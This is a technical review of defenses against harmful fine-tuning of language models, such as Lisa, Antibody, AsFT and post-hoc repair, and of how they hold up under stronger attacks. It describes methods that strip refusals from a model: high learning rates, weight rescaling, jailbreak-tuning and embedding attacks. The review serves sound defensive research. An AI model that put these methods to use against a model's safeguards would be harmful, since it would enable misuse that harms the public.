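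SAM is less exposed to this problem because its step follows the gradient, which tends to lead where the loss is steep. That may be why perturbing all the weights did nearly as well as perturbing only the selected ones in Yang and colleagues' comparison. But a step computed from safe answers, as in Vaccine, or from a customer's task may not resemble the one an attacker would take.

Guo and colleagues' results with adaptive SAM, which scales the perturbation to the size of each weight, are consistent with this. In the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, using adaptive SAM during fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples reduced attack success from 59.6% to 42.1%. LoRA, which restricts the update's directions and has no flatness term, reduced it to 11.0%. LoRA may also have changed the model less overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting directions.

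Protecting a fixed set of directions has its own risk, because the sensitive subspace can rotate as the weights move, so directions that were harmless when the developer chose the set may later become harmful. It's also unclear how cleanly safety can be separated from the model's other behavior, and *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues against a clean separation, as its title indicates. If a customer's task needs the same steep directions as refusal, flattening them won't keep ordinary training from moving the weights along them.

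## Defenses a provider applies while fine-tuning on customer data

A provider that runs customer fine-tuning on its own machines can also defend the model during training. The provider sets the optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and any penalty added to the loss, so an attacker can't raise the learning rate to compensate for a flatter loss or keep training until the refusals are gone.

The provider could also screen the data, but this isn't enough on its own because benign examples can weaken safety too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* points out that these examples can pass through toxicity filters entirely undetected.

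The provider must repeat the extra computation for every fine-tuning request. The defense also gives no protection once the weights are public, since anyone who has them can fine-tune without it.

### Lisa: staying near a safe point

Huang's group introduced an early method of this kind, Lisa, in 2024. Training alternates between the customer's data and the provider's own safe demonstrations. In both phases, a proximal term penalizes distance from the weights $\tilde w$ at the last switch:

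$$\ell(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|w-\tilde w\|^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the dataset in use and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because $\tilde w$ changes at every switch, the model can still drift a long way in total. The regular return to safe demonstrations has to correct for that.

Keeping a model near its starting point, as Lisa does, only helps if that point is safe. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Lisa on two versions of Llama-2-7B in *AsFT*, apparently the base model and the safety-trained one. After fine-tuning on clean news-sorting data, the harmful score was 26.4 starting from the base model and 2.4 starting from the safety-trained one.

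### Antibody: flattening the harmful loss first

Antibody, from Nguyen and colleagues, defends the model at both stages. During alignment, it aims for weights where an attacker can't lower the harmful loss much by moving a short distance. With $h$ for the harmful loss, the quantity to minimize is

$$S(w)=h(w)-\min_{\|w'-w\|\le\rho}h(w')$$

Antibody minimizes the alignment loss $f$ over the weights that minimize $S$. It approximates the inner minimum with one normalized gradient step, which makes $S$ the same as the bracketed term in Booster's objective.

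The new part is how Antibody balances $S$ against $f$. At each step it looks for the update direction $\delta$ closest to $\nabla f$ that still reduces $S$ by a required amount $m$:

$$\min_\delta\;\tfrac12\|\nabla f-\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla S^\top\delta\ge m$$

The solution is $\delta=\nabla f+\lambda_t\nabla S$. Nguyen and colleagues set $m=\xi\|\nabla S\|^2$, and the weight on $\nabla S$ then simplifies to

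$$\lambda_t=\max\left(0,\;\xi-\frac{\nabla S^\top\nabla f}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\right)$$

Antibody uses $\xi=5$, the same value as Booster's fixed weight, so it in effect adjusts that weight up or down at each step. Suppose $\nabla f$ has length 1 and $\nabla S$ has length 0.1. If the two are at right angles, $\lambda_t$ is 5. If they conflict slightly, with a cosine of −0.2, $\lambda_t$ rises to 7. If the cosine is 0.5, $\lambda_t$ falls to zero because learning to refuse already flattens the harmful loss fast enough.

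A small $S$ alone doesn't make a model safe, because the harmful loss can also be flat at a low value. Nguyen and colleagues write that minimizing the alignment loss forces the harmful loss to stay high. The Booster experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the harmful loss stayed low while the model learned to refuse.

### Antibody: down-weighting what the model would refuse

During customer fine-tuning, Antibody uses the model's own refusals to decide how much to learn from each example. For a prompt $x_i$ with the customer's answer $y_i$, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a generic refusal $y_r$, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one across the batch:

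$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi_w(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_w(y_r\mid x_i)},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Each example's gradient then counts in proportion to $q_i$. The temperature $\tau$, which is 1 in the experiments, controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Suppose a batch has 13 benign examples that each score 2, and three harmful ones that each score −2. The harmful examples would get 19% of the weight in an ordinary update, but here they get 0.4%.

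Antibody recomputes each example's weight at every step, so the weights depend on the model continuing to prefer refusals. If early harmful updates eroded that preference, harmful examples would gain weight and do more damage. The alignment stage helps prevent this by making those early updates small. At the start of customer fine-tuning, harmful examples had smaller gradients than benign ones after Antibody's alignment, but not after ordinary alignment.

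The alignment stage also includes a term designed specifically to support the weighting. Antibody takes a simulated harmful step of length $\rho$ and trains the model to give a generic refusal from the shifted weights. The full alignment objective is

$$f(w)+\lambda_t\,S(w)+\lambda_{ref}\,\ell_{ref}\!\left(w-\rho\,\frac{\nabla h}{\|\nabla h\|}\right)$$

where $\ell_{ref}$ is the loss on those refusals and $\lambda_{ref}$ is 0.05.

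The weighting can only catch examples that the aligned model is more likely to refuse than answer, so Qi and colleagues' ten non-toxic obedience examples would probably get ordinary weights. As a harder test, Nguyen and colleagues mixed in 100 openly harmful examples from a different source than their alignment data. The scores of harmful and benign examples were well separated and moved further apart during training. They report these scores but not the fine-tuned model's harmful score.

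Nguyen and colleagues also argue that updates from benign examples do not affect harmful behaviour, because benign and harmful examples are dissimilar. Evidence in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* contradicts this. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and found that the direction that improves the task and the direction that makes the model more harmful had a cosine similarity above 0.3 in many layers throughout training, which is very large for a space with so many dimensions. Antibody has no mechanism for removing that overlap from benign gradients.

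### What Antibody achieved

The main experiments use Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all at least two years old. Each customer dataset has 1,000 examples (700 for AlpacaEval), 20% of them harmful. Both training stages use LoRA. The table shows averages over SST2, AG News and GSM8K.

| Model and measure | Ordinary alignment | Lisa | Booster | Booster, then Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
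| Llama-2-7B, harmful score | 31.6 | 16.6 | 13.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, task accuracy | 63.0 | 62.1 | 65.2 | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B, harmful score | 26.5 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2-7B, task accuracy | 81.2 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful score | 37.6 | 27.0 | 23.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, task accuracy | 78.4 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 79.2 |

These harmful scores are very low, but Booster followed by Lisa does nearly as well, and better on Gemma. Most of the improvement over earlier methods therefore seems to come from defending at both stages rather than from Antibody's particular rules. Antibody's clearest advantage over the combination is on Llama-2-7B, where its task accuracy is 2.7 points higher.

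Antibody's harmful score also stays low as the share of harmful data grows. On GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, it was 1.0 with clean data and 1.3 with 25% harmful data. Over the same range, Booster's score rose from 1.4 to 13.5 and Lisa's from 1.0 to 8.2.

On AlpacaEval, again the exception, Antibody scored 24.2, compared with 39.5 for ordinary alignment and 11.4 for Lisa, and its task performance was about the same as Lisa's. Unlike Lisa, Antibody has to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and its weighting may do this less well on open-ended instructions. As written, the score adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a long harmless answer can score as low as a harmful one.

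### Which of Antibody's stages does the work

Nguyen and colleagues added Antibody's components one at a time on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B:

| Configuration | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment and fine-tuning | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| With the flatness term in alignment | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| With weighted customer fine-tuning as well | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| With the refusal term in alignment as well | 1.2 | 15.1 |

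Flattening alone removed a little under half of the harm and did worse than Booster, which scored 9.1 on the same task with a fixed weight on nearly the same term. But on AG News, giving Booster the adaptive weight lowered its score from 15.9 to 9.0, so it's hard to tell how much the adaptive weight helps.

The comparison leaves out the most useful case, weighted fine-tuning of an ordinarily aligned model. Without it, we can't say whether the second stage needs a flat harmful loss or only a model that refuses. Some indirect evidence suggests that the weighting provides much of the protection. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the alignment data from 4,972 examples to 1,000, Booster's average harmful score rose to 39.3, which means that flattening had largely failed, but Antibody's score was still only 6.4.

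The refusal term helps mainly through weighted fine-tuning. Adding the term to Booster without weighted fine-tuning lowered the harmful score from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 customer examples but raised it from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500.

Aligning Llama-2-7B took 5.8 hours with Antibody, 5.1 with Booster and 1.0 with ordinary alignment, but the provider does this only once. Customer fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, a 77% increase that recurs with every request. The paper describes this overhead as minimal, though its limitations section describes the repeated overhead as a particular concern.

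Antibody's harmful score starts to rise sharply at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, ten times the default. This matters less than it would for an open-weight model, because the provider can refuse to train at that rate.

### AsFT: anchoring updates to the alignment direction

AsFT leaves the loss landscape as it is and restricts where customer fine-tuning can take the weights. It needs the published base model as well as the aligned one, and their difference defines the alignment direction:

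$$a=w_{aligned}-w_{base}$$

This direction captures more than safety, because the aligned model was also trained to follow instructions, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* notes in describing the earlier method Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA uses the same weight difference, but only after fine-tuning. It projects an update onto the subspace defined by that difference if the original and projected updates are too dissimilar.

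AsFT instead applies a penalty throughout training. With $d$ for the displacement since fine-tuning began, it minimizes

$$\ell_{task}(w)+\lambda\,\|(I-C)\,d\|^2,\qquad C=a\,(a^\top a)^{-1}a^\top$$

The matrix $C$ keeps the part of $d$ that lies along $a$, so the penalty falls on everything at right angles to it.

The reason for this penalty is what Yang and colleagues call a "narrow safety basin". They measured how far the weights could move before the model became unsafe. In Llama-2, the weights could move 13 times farther along $a$ than along a direction obtained by harmful fine-tuning. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

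That is good evidence that some directions are far more dangerous than others, but not that directions orthogonal to $a$ are dangerous in general. Nearly every random direction is almost orthogonal to $a$, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate random perturbations well. The basin is narrow in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, which is one of billions of directions.

Yang and colleagues also found that harmful updates have a cosine of only about 0.0006 with $a$, smaller than the 0.0085 they measured for random directions. They take this as confirmation that the alignment direction encodes safety, but a cosine near zero mostly shows that the two directions are unrelated. It also implies that harmful fine-tuning doesn't undo safety training by moving back towards the base model, since the cosine would then be clearly negative. They report no cosine for benign updates, so it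 isn't clear that the penalty affects harmful and benign training differently.

### What AsFT achieved, and why it may work

The following harmful scores are for 1,000 customer examples with a 10% harmful share. The starting points are the vendors' own chat models.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa (aligned start) | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST2 | 48.0 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
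| Llama-2-7B, AG News | 17.6 | 16.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 56.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 20.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 73.6 | 19.6 | 26.4 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B, AG News | 49.2 | 27.6 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AG News | 32.0 | 14.7 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

AsFT averaged 65.6% task accuracy over the four Llama-2 tasks, compared with 63.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62.2% for Safe LoRA. Yang and colleagues also varied the source of the harmful data, which few studies of these defenses do. AsFT lowered the harmful score for all four sources, though the score was still 14.4 with BeaverTails. Any $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 worked reasonably well.

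The results are strong, but the direction may have little to do with them. If $a$ is a single vector, the penalty leaves one direction free and covers all the rest. For a harmful update with the cosine reported above, it covers 99.99996% of the squared length. AsFT would then be almost the same as a penalty on the total distance from the starting weights. (If $a$ is a matrix for each layer instead, $C$ projects onto its columns. For a square matrix of full rank, that is the whole space, and the penalty disappears. The outcome therefore depends on details of the implementation.)

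Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing movement along $a$ instead, and concluded that the choice of direction matters because the harmful score stayed high. But almost none of the movement is along $a$, so this penalty would have no effect whether or not $a$ is special. A more useful control would penalize the total distance $\|d\|^2$, or movement at right angles to a random vector.

The AsFT paper also tests a version for cases where the base model isn't available. It uses harmful data to estimate dangerous directions and steers training away from them. Averaged over five dataset sizes on AG News, this version scored 9.0, compared with 3.2 for AsFT and 14.8 for ordinary fine-tuning (lower is better). Blocking specific harmful directions did worse than restraining almost all movement, which fits the distance explanation, although poor estimates of the directions could also explain the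 result.

### Anchoring compared with flattening

The forgetting bound depends on the curvature $H$ of the alignment loss and the displacement $d$. Flattening reduces $H$ before the customer's data arrives, and anchoring limits $d$ during training.

Anchoring doesn't require predicting the attack, and more training doesn't weaken its limit on how far the weights can move. If the customer's data produces a constant gradient $g$, a penalty of $\lambda\|d\|^2$, where $d$ is the displacement from the anchor, stops the weights at a distance of $\|g\|/2\lambda$. The same limit applies to honest customers, so one whose task needs a large change will get a worse model. AG News and SST2 need little change, so they're a lenient test of this drawback.

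A model trained to have a flat loss around its weights keeps that property after release, at least until an attacker moves the weights out of the flat region, whereas an anchor applies only when the provider's own training code runs the fine-tuning.

Researchers have not settled which updates to restrict. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* proposes SPF, which keeps updates at right angles to safety directions, while AsFT penalizes updates at right angles to its alignment direction. These constraints need not conflict, because the two methods define their directions differently. SPF uses safety gradients, along which the safety loss changes fastest. AsFT uses the overall change in weights from the base model to the aligned one, and the safety loss need not change quickly in that direction at the aligned model.

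### SAM as the customer fine-tuning optimizer

A provider could also use SAM itself for customer fine-tuning, which would flatten the loss on the customer's task. Researchers have mostly done this to improve performance on new data. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the variants of SAM into those that adjust the perturbation radius, those that speed up or improve the optimization, and those that redefine sharpness. None of these goals involves preserving an earlier ability such as refusal.

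Guo and colleagues provide the most direct safety evidence. They report that adaptive SAM and LoRA each substantially reduced the damage from fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, but both became less effective with 5,000. MMLU scores also fell, which suggests that larger runs cause general forgetting in addition to the early loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues conclude that both methods slow this early loss but don't prevent damage from building up.

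SAM is unlikely to protect refusals reliably, because the customer's loss contains no information about safety. If the customer's data is harmful, SAM would steer training towards weights where the loss on harmful answers is both low and flat, which might make the harmful behaviour harder to remove afterwards. Guo and colleagues used benign data, so their experiment doesn't test this.

Safety-Aware Probing (SAP), from Wu and colleagues, adds a safety signal to fine-tuning. It inserts a small adjustable vector, the probe, into the output of selected layers. An inner step updates the probe using the difference between the loss on safe answers and the loss on harmful ones. An outer step then trains the weights on the customer's data with the probe in place. The aim is to keep the weights from moving in harmful directions as training lowers the loss on the customer's data.

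Fine-tuning with SAP left three models with an average harmful score of 23.1, compared with 37.4 for ordinary fine-tuning and 26.2 for mixing in safety examples. The models had averaged 32.5 before any fine-tuning, so SAP made them safer, which suggests it works partly as additional safety training. When 25% of the data was harmful, SAP lowered Llama-2's score from 30.9 to 29.1, while the other methods raised it to between 32.2 and 39.4. SAP requires more computation per step than ordinary fine-tuning.

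On this evidence, plain SAM is mainly a tool for task generalization, with a safety benefit that fades as benign runs get longer.

### Repairing the model after fine-tuning

The provider can also let customer fine-tuning run normally and repair the model afterward. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that repair should be easy because fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content almost unchanged.

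To measure this, they computed the loss of a Llama-3 8B model on a 20-by-20 grid of nearby weights, before and after fine-tuning. The grid's two directions came from gradients on harmful and benign inputs. At each point they estimated the local curvature with the Laplacian $\nabla^2L$, then compared the two grids:

$$\text{structural difference}=1-\left|\operatorname{corr}\!\left(\nabla^2L_{before},\,\nabla^2L_{after}\right)\right|$$

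The difference was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. The losses on individual harmful prompts stayed correlated, at 0.99 after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.85 to 0.99 after full fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) report lower correlations for Mistral (0.77) and Gemma 2 (0.80) in a preprint with the same title.

These numbers don't show that safety survives, because a correlation ignores any shift or rescaling that affects every point alike. If the loss on every harmful example fell from 8 to 1, the correlation would be perfect and the model could still be unsafe. In their experiments, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%, even though its loss landscape had supposedly barely changed. The harmful dataset also consists of instructions, so its loss may reflect how predictable the requests are more than how likely the model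 is to comply. The grid covers only one model, two directions and 32 samples.

The repair method itself doesn't depend on this claim. It looks for the change $\Delta$ that raises the loss on harmful examples the most without much harm to the customer's task. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $H$ now for the Hessian of the customer's loss, the problem is

$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\epsilon^2$$

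and the solution points along $H^{-1}g$. Suppose $g$ is equally large in two directions, and the customer's loss has a curvature of 100 in one and 1 in the other. The repair then moves 100 times further in the flatter direction, where the customer loses least. This puts flatness in the customer's loss to good use, because the provider can pick a safer model from many that do the task about equally well. Bach and colleagues approximate $H^{-1}$ with L-BFGS, a standard method that avoids computing the full matrix, and apply the repair to the LoRA weights.

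They fine-tuned three models on Dolly and tested them on 382 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Vaccine | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 21.3 | 11.0 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.3 | – | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

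SaLoRA, the strongest baseline, adds a fixed module during fine-tuning to keep new features at right angles to the original safety features. The repair raised the loss on the customer's task by 0.1 to 0.2, which is small compared with the improvement from fine-tuning, which lowered the loss from 3.6 to 1.2 on Qwen. The repair removed 57–75% of harmful responses after full fine-tuning, compared with 88% or more after LoRA.

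The repaired refusals remain shallow. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of an answer, the repaired Llama-3.1-8B complied 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original model. The repaired Qwen model also tolerated random weight perturbations much better than the unrepaired one, but robustness to random changes is weak evidence of robustness to an attack.

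Dolly contains no deliberately harmful examples, so the main experiments cover accidental damage. Training on harmful answers would lower the loss that the repair has to raise, so the repair might need a much larger change. Testing the repair after a standard attack, such as fine-tuning on a dataset with 20% harmful examples, would show whether it can replace a defense during training or can only fix accidental damage.

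## How the defenses fare under stronger attacks

Most of the results so far come from a defense's own developers, who chose the attack and usually fixed its settings in advance. A provider can enforce those settings on its own machines, but anyone who has the weights can change them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) used several case studies to warn against relying too heavily on defenses meant for public weights. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) cites a later review that found a large gap between claims and outside tests. Papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the most that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred.

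### What a fair test needs

An attacker will try several learning rates and run lengths, so a test should include several of each. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, reports in its appendix that a higher learning rate defeated the method. The main results don't include that attack.

A test also needs several random seeds, which fix chance elements such as the order of the training examples. At the same learning rate, RepNoise held for three passes over the data with one seed but failed within a single pass with another. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* found the same instability when comparing RepNoise with its own method, BECON. After a 20-pass attack, RepNoise's harmful scores with three seeds were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, and BECON's were 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. RepNoise did much better than BECON with the first seed, but worse on average.

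The models being compared should have similar abilities, because a broken model can look safe, or look harmful even though it is useless to anyone. When Hossain and colleagues didn't limit how much ability the model could lose, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful after full fine-tuning had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

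Finally, the test should include attacks that were not used to develop the defense. For example, TAR at first failed against an attack that began with harmless text, a pattern its training had not included.

Recording only when a model crosses a safety threshold can hide large differences before that point. Two models can pass 60% accuracy on hazardous questions at the same fine-tuning step even if one stayed at 30% until just before and the other hovered at 59%. *TamperTest* therefore tracks safety throughout fine-tuning and summarizes the curve in one number, the tamper resistance integral. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models run rigorous safety evaluations, so they may not be doing much of this testing themselves.

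### A thirtyfold range of learning rates

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked ten existing defenses against relearning. They used models that other groups had released, which avoids the risk of reimplementing a defense badly. They attacked each model with full fine-tuning on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others.

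Each run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model became twice as bad at predicting ordinary text, or after 510 steps (three passes over the data). The runs covered five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest, with three seeds at each. Lower rates didn't bring accuracy to 60% within 510 steps, and higher rates broke the models.

The table gives the average number of steps to failure. Where a model never failed, the final accuracy is in brackets.

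| Model | Accuracy before attack | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| NPO | 28% | over 510 (51%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | over 510 (46%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 33% | over 510 (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | – | – | – | over 510 (48%) | 126 |

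All but the last are 8-billion-parameter Llama models, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they are Llama 3 or 3.1.

SAM seems to help at the lowest rate, where the model trained with it finished 5 points below plain NPO and the standard deviation between seeds was about 2 points or less. At the four higher rates, SAM added 7, 0, 3 and 17 steps. The first three differences are smaller than the ten-step interval at which Rosati and colleagues seem to have tested the models. The 17-step difference is larger, but NPO's result at that rate had a standard deviation of 25 steps, so three runs can't establish that SAM caused it.

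GradDiff, another of the ten methods, varied so much between runs that a single run could be misleading. At five times the lowest rate, it lasted 223 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures are consistent with one run lasting all 510 steps and two failing after about 80.

Two features of the test may make the defenses look more alike than they are. The learning rate climbs over the first tenth of a run, or about 51 steps, and most failures at the higher rates came before it reached its peak. Until then, each step is larger than the last, so even a noticeably more resistant model lasts only a few steps longer. The 60% threshold is also well above the undefended model's 48%, so the attack has to teach the model something new as well as restore what it lost, and unlearning isn't designed to prevent new learning.

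The undefended model took 10 to 30 steps to pass the threshold at the four higher rates. NPO added 20 to 36 steps, so most of the protection came from the unlearning itself and little from SAM.

Rosati and colleagues excluded Vaccine, saying it requires control over the later training. This seems mistaken, because Vaccine works only in the alignment stage. We therefore can't tell from the sweep how perturbing activations would have performed.

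### Why SAM's earlier gains can still be real

Fan and colleagues found that SAM clearly reduced relearning on 20 to 60 samples. Their finding can hold even if SAM makes little difference in most of the sweep.

The small attack stopped early, when a short delay still produced a visible gap in accuracy. About 33 samples would damage plain NPO as much as 60 damaged the SAM model, so SAM delayed the attack by about 27 samples. In the larger attack, at five times the lowest rate in the sweep, SAM added a delay of seven steps, or 42 questions. Samples and questions are different units, but the delays are of a similar order. The gain that looked substantial in the small attack therefore amounts to a few steps in the larger one.

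The learning rate probably matters too. If SAM flattens the forget loss only within a limited distance, an attack with a low learning rate stays inside the flat region for many more steps. That would explain why SAM was still ahead after 510 steps (more than 3,000 question presentations) at the lowest rate.

Other differences between the experiments could explain some of the discrepancy. Fan and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7B-beta on biology texts, while the sweep trained Llama models directly on questions like those in the test. Running the small text-based attack on the Llama models at all five learning rates would show how much of the discrepancy comes from the learning rate.

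### TAR, RepNoise and filtered data under stress

TAR lasted longer than NPO at all four higher rates. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that TAR is the first method to hold up under the red-teaming they consider, but in the sweep it held up only at the lowest rate, where 510 steps raised its accuracy by only about 2 points. It failed after 126 steps at five times that rate and after 66 steps at the highest rate. At the highest rate, it barely outlasted NPO with SAM, which takes far less computation to train.

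Rosati and colleagues also attacked released TAR and RepNoise models with harmful examples from BeaverTails. This time they counted the steps until a classifier judged 60% of the answers harmful.

| Model | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 293 | 96 | 76 | 63 | 40 |
| TAR | over 2,597 (58%) | 103 | 76 | 76 | 46 |
| RepNoise | over 2,597 (10%) | 216 | 143 | 130 | 63 |

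RepNoise did worse than NPO on biology, but here it roughly doubled the steps to failure at most rates. TAR lasted barely longer than the undefended model except at the lowest rate, where it finished just short of the threshold. RepNoise was designed for harmful fine-tuning, so its better result isn't surprising. Neither method protected well against both attacks, and a developer releasing a model would need protection from both.

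*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data instead of suppressing it after training. At ten times the lowest learning rate, the resulting model withstood all 510 steps of the attack, while NPO, TAR and RepNoise failed within 70. At the highest rate, it lasted 126 steps, about twice as long as TAR.

This suggests that teaching a model knowledge it never learned is harder than restoring knowledge that later training has suppressed. But the comparison is loose, because the base model is different and needs a higher learning rate to learn the material even without filtering. Rosati and colleagues also got the filtered model past 60% in about 200 steps by averaging each update over many more examples. Each of those steps requires much more computation than an ordinary one, so the step count understates how much computation the attack used.

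Another attack, which the defenses had not been built to resist, first rescales some of the weights. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but increases the curvature of its loss. The attacker then fine-tunes the model as before. Plain NPO and NPO with SAM had both survived 510 steps at a low learning rate, but after the rescaling they failed in 73 and 70 steps, respectively. That is about as quickly as they failed when the attacker used a learning rate five times higher without rescaling. Surviving a slow attack therefore gives little assurance when the attacker can also alter the model before training it.

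### TamperBench: searching for the best attack

The sweep varied one setting of one kind of attack. TamperBench, the benchmark from Hossain and colleagues, searches more widely and focuses on refusals. Its main comparison covers 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five, including TAR, are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened.

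The nine attacks are:

- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful data
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on benign data
- harmful fine-tuning in another language (French)
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which trains on harmful examples that include a jailbreak prompt
- an embedding attack, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights alone

Hossain and colleagues use an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings for each model and fine-tuning attack. They discard any run that lowers the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, then report the most harmful remaining run. They measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They didn't search over settings for the embedding attack because each run took too much compute.

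Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The strongest attack overall, a form of jailbreak-tuning that sets the model's goals against each other, averaged 0.84 and was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA, so restricting the attacker to LoRA's few directions offered almost no protection. Benign fine-tuning did less damage but still weakened refusals. Preliminary tests on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct found no sign that larger models resist attacks better.

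TAR did best among the hardened models, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the original Llama model. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the original scored about 45%. Part of that drop came from TAR not answering with a letter as instructed, but it still scored only 24% under a more lenient grader.

This also exposes a weakness in the benchmark's limit on lost ability. Because the limit is relative, an attacked TAR model needs to score only about 16%, while the attacked original must score about 40%. The two are therefore compared at different levels of ability, and a less able model tends to give less specific harmful answers. Some of TAR's benefit is real, though, because after malicious attacks it still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the original.

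### Booster and T-Vaccine in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves on three 8-billion-parameter models, using the settings from the original papers. The seven include Booster and T-Vaccine but not Vaccine.

Booster made almost no difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, its average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. T-Vaccine still averaged at least 0.70 on the two Llama models, and it had badly damaged them before the attacks began, lowering their MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, slightly worse than guessing. The instruction-tuned model often copied an example from the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. T-Vaccine's developers measured ability only after customer fine-tuning, which might restore some of it, so the method may never have been suited to models that people use as released.

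Booster's failure probably isn't due to a faulty implementation, because Hossain and colleagues checked theirs on Llama-2-7B, where it cut the StrongREJECT score after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. The original settings may transfer poorly to newer models, since Booster is sensitive to its penalty weight and step length.

They therefore tuned Booster's settings against a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. At the benchmark's batch size of 16, that is about 1,000 examples, about 20 of them harmful. After tuning the defense, they searched again for the best attack settings, so the defense couldn't succeed just by fitting one known attack. The tuned Booster lowered the score under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR, tuned the same way, lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

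None of this helped against the full-strength LoRA attack, where every configuration of both defenses scored at least 0.82. Even after tuning, Booster also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points, compared with 14 points under the original settings.

### Whether the defenses still raise costs

A defense can be worthwhile without stopping every attacker, because making attacks more expensive could deter some people. On the biology questions, attacking a model defended with TAR took roughly three to seven times as many steps as attacking an undefended model at the four higher rates, but the extra steps cost little.

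A forum essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or 2 cents each. At that price, TAR's largest delay at those rates, 96 steps, would cost the attacker about $2, and SAM's largest, 17 steps, would cost 34 cents. The true price depends on model size and batch size, and the essay notes that these models are small. It also says that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps grows with model size, so the delay could matter more for a very large model.

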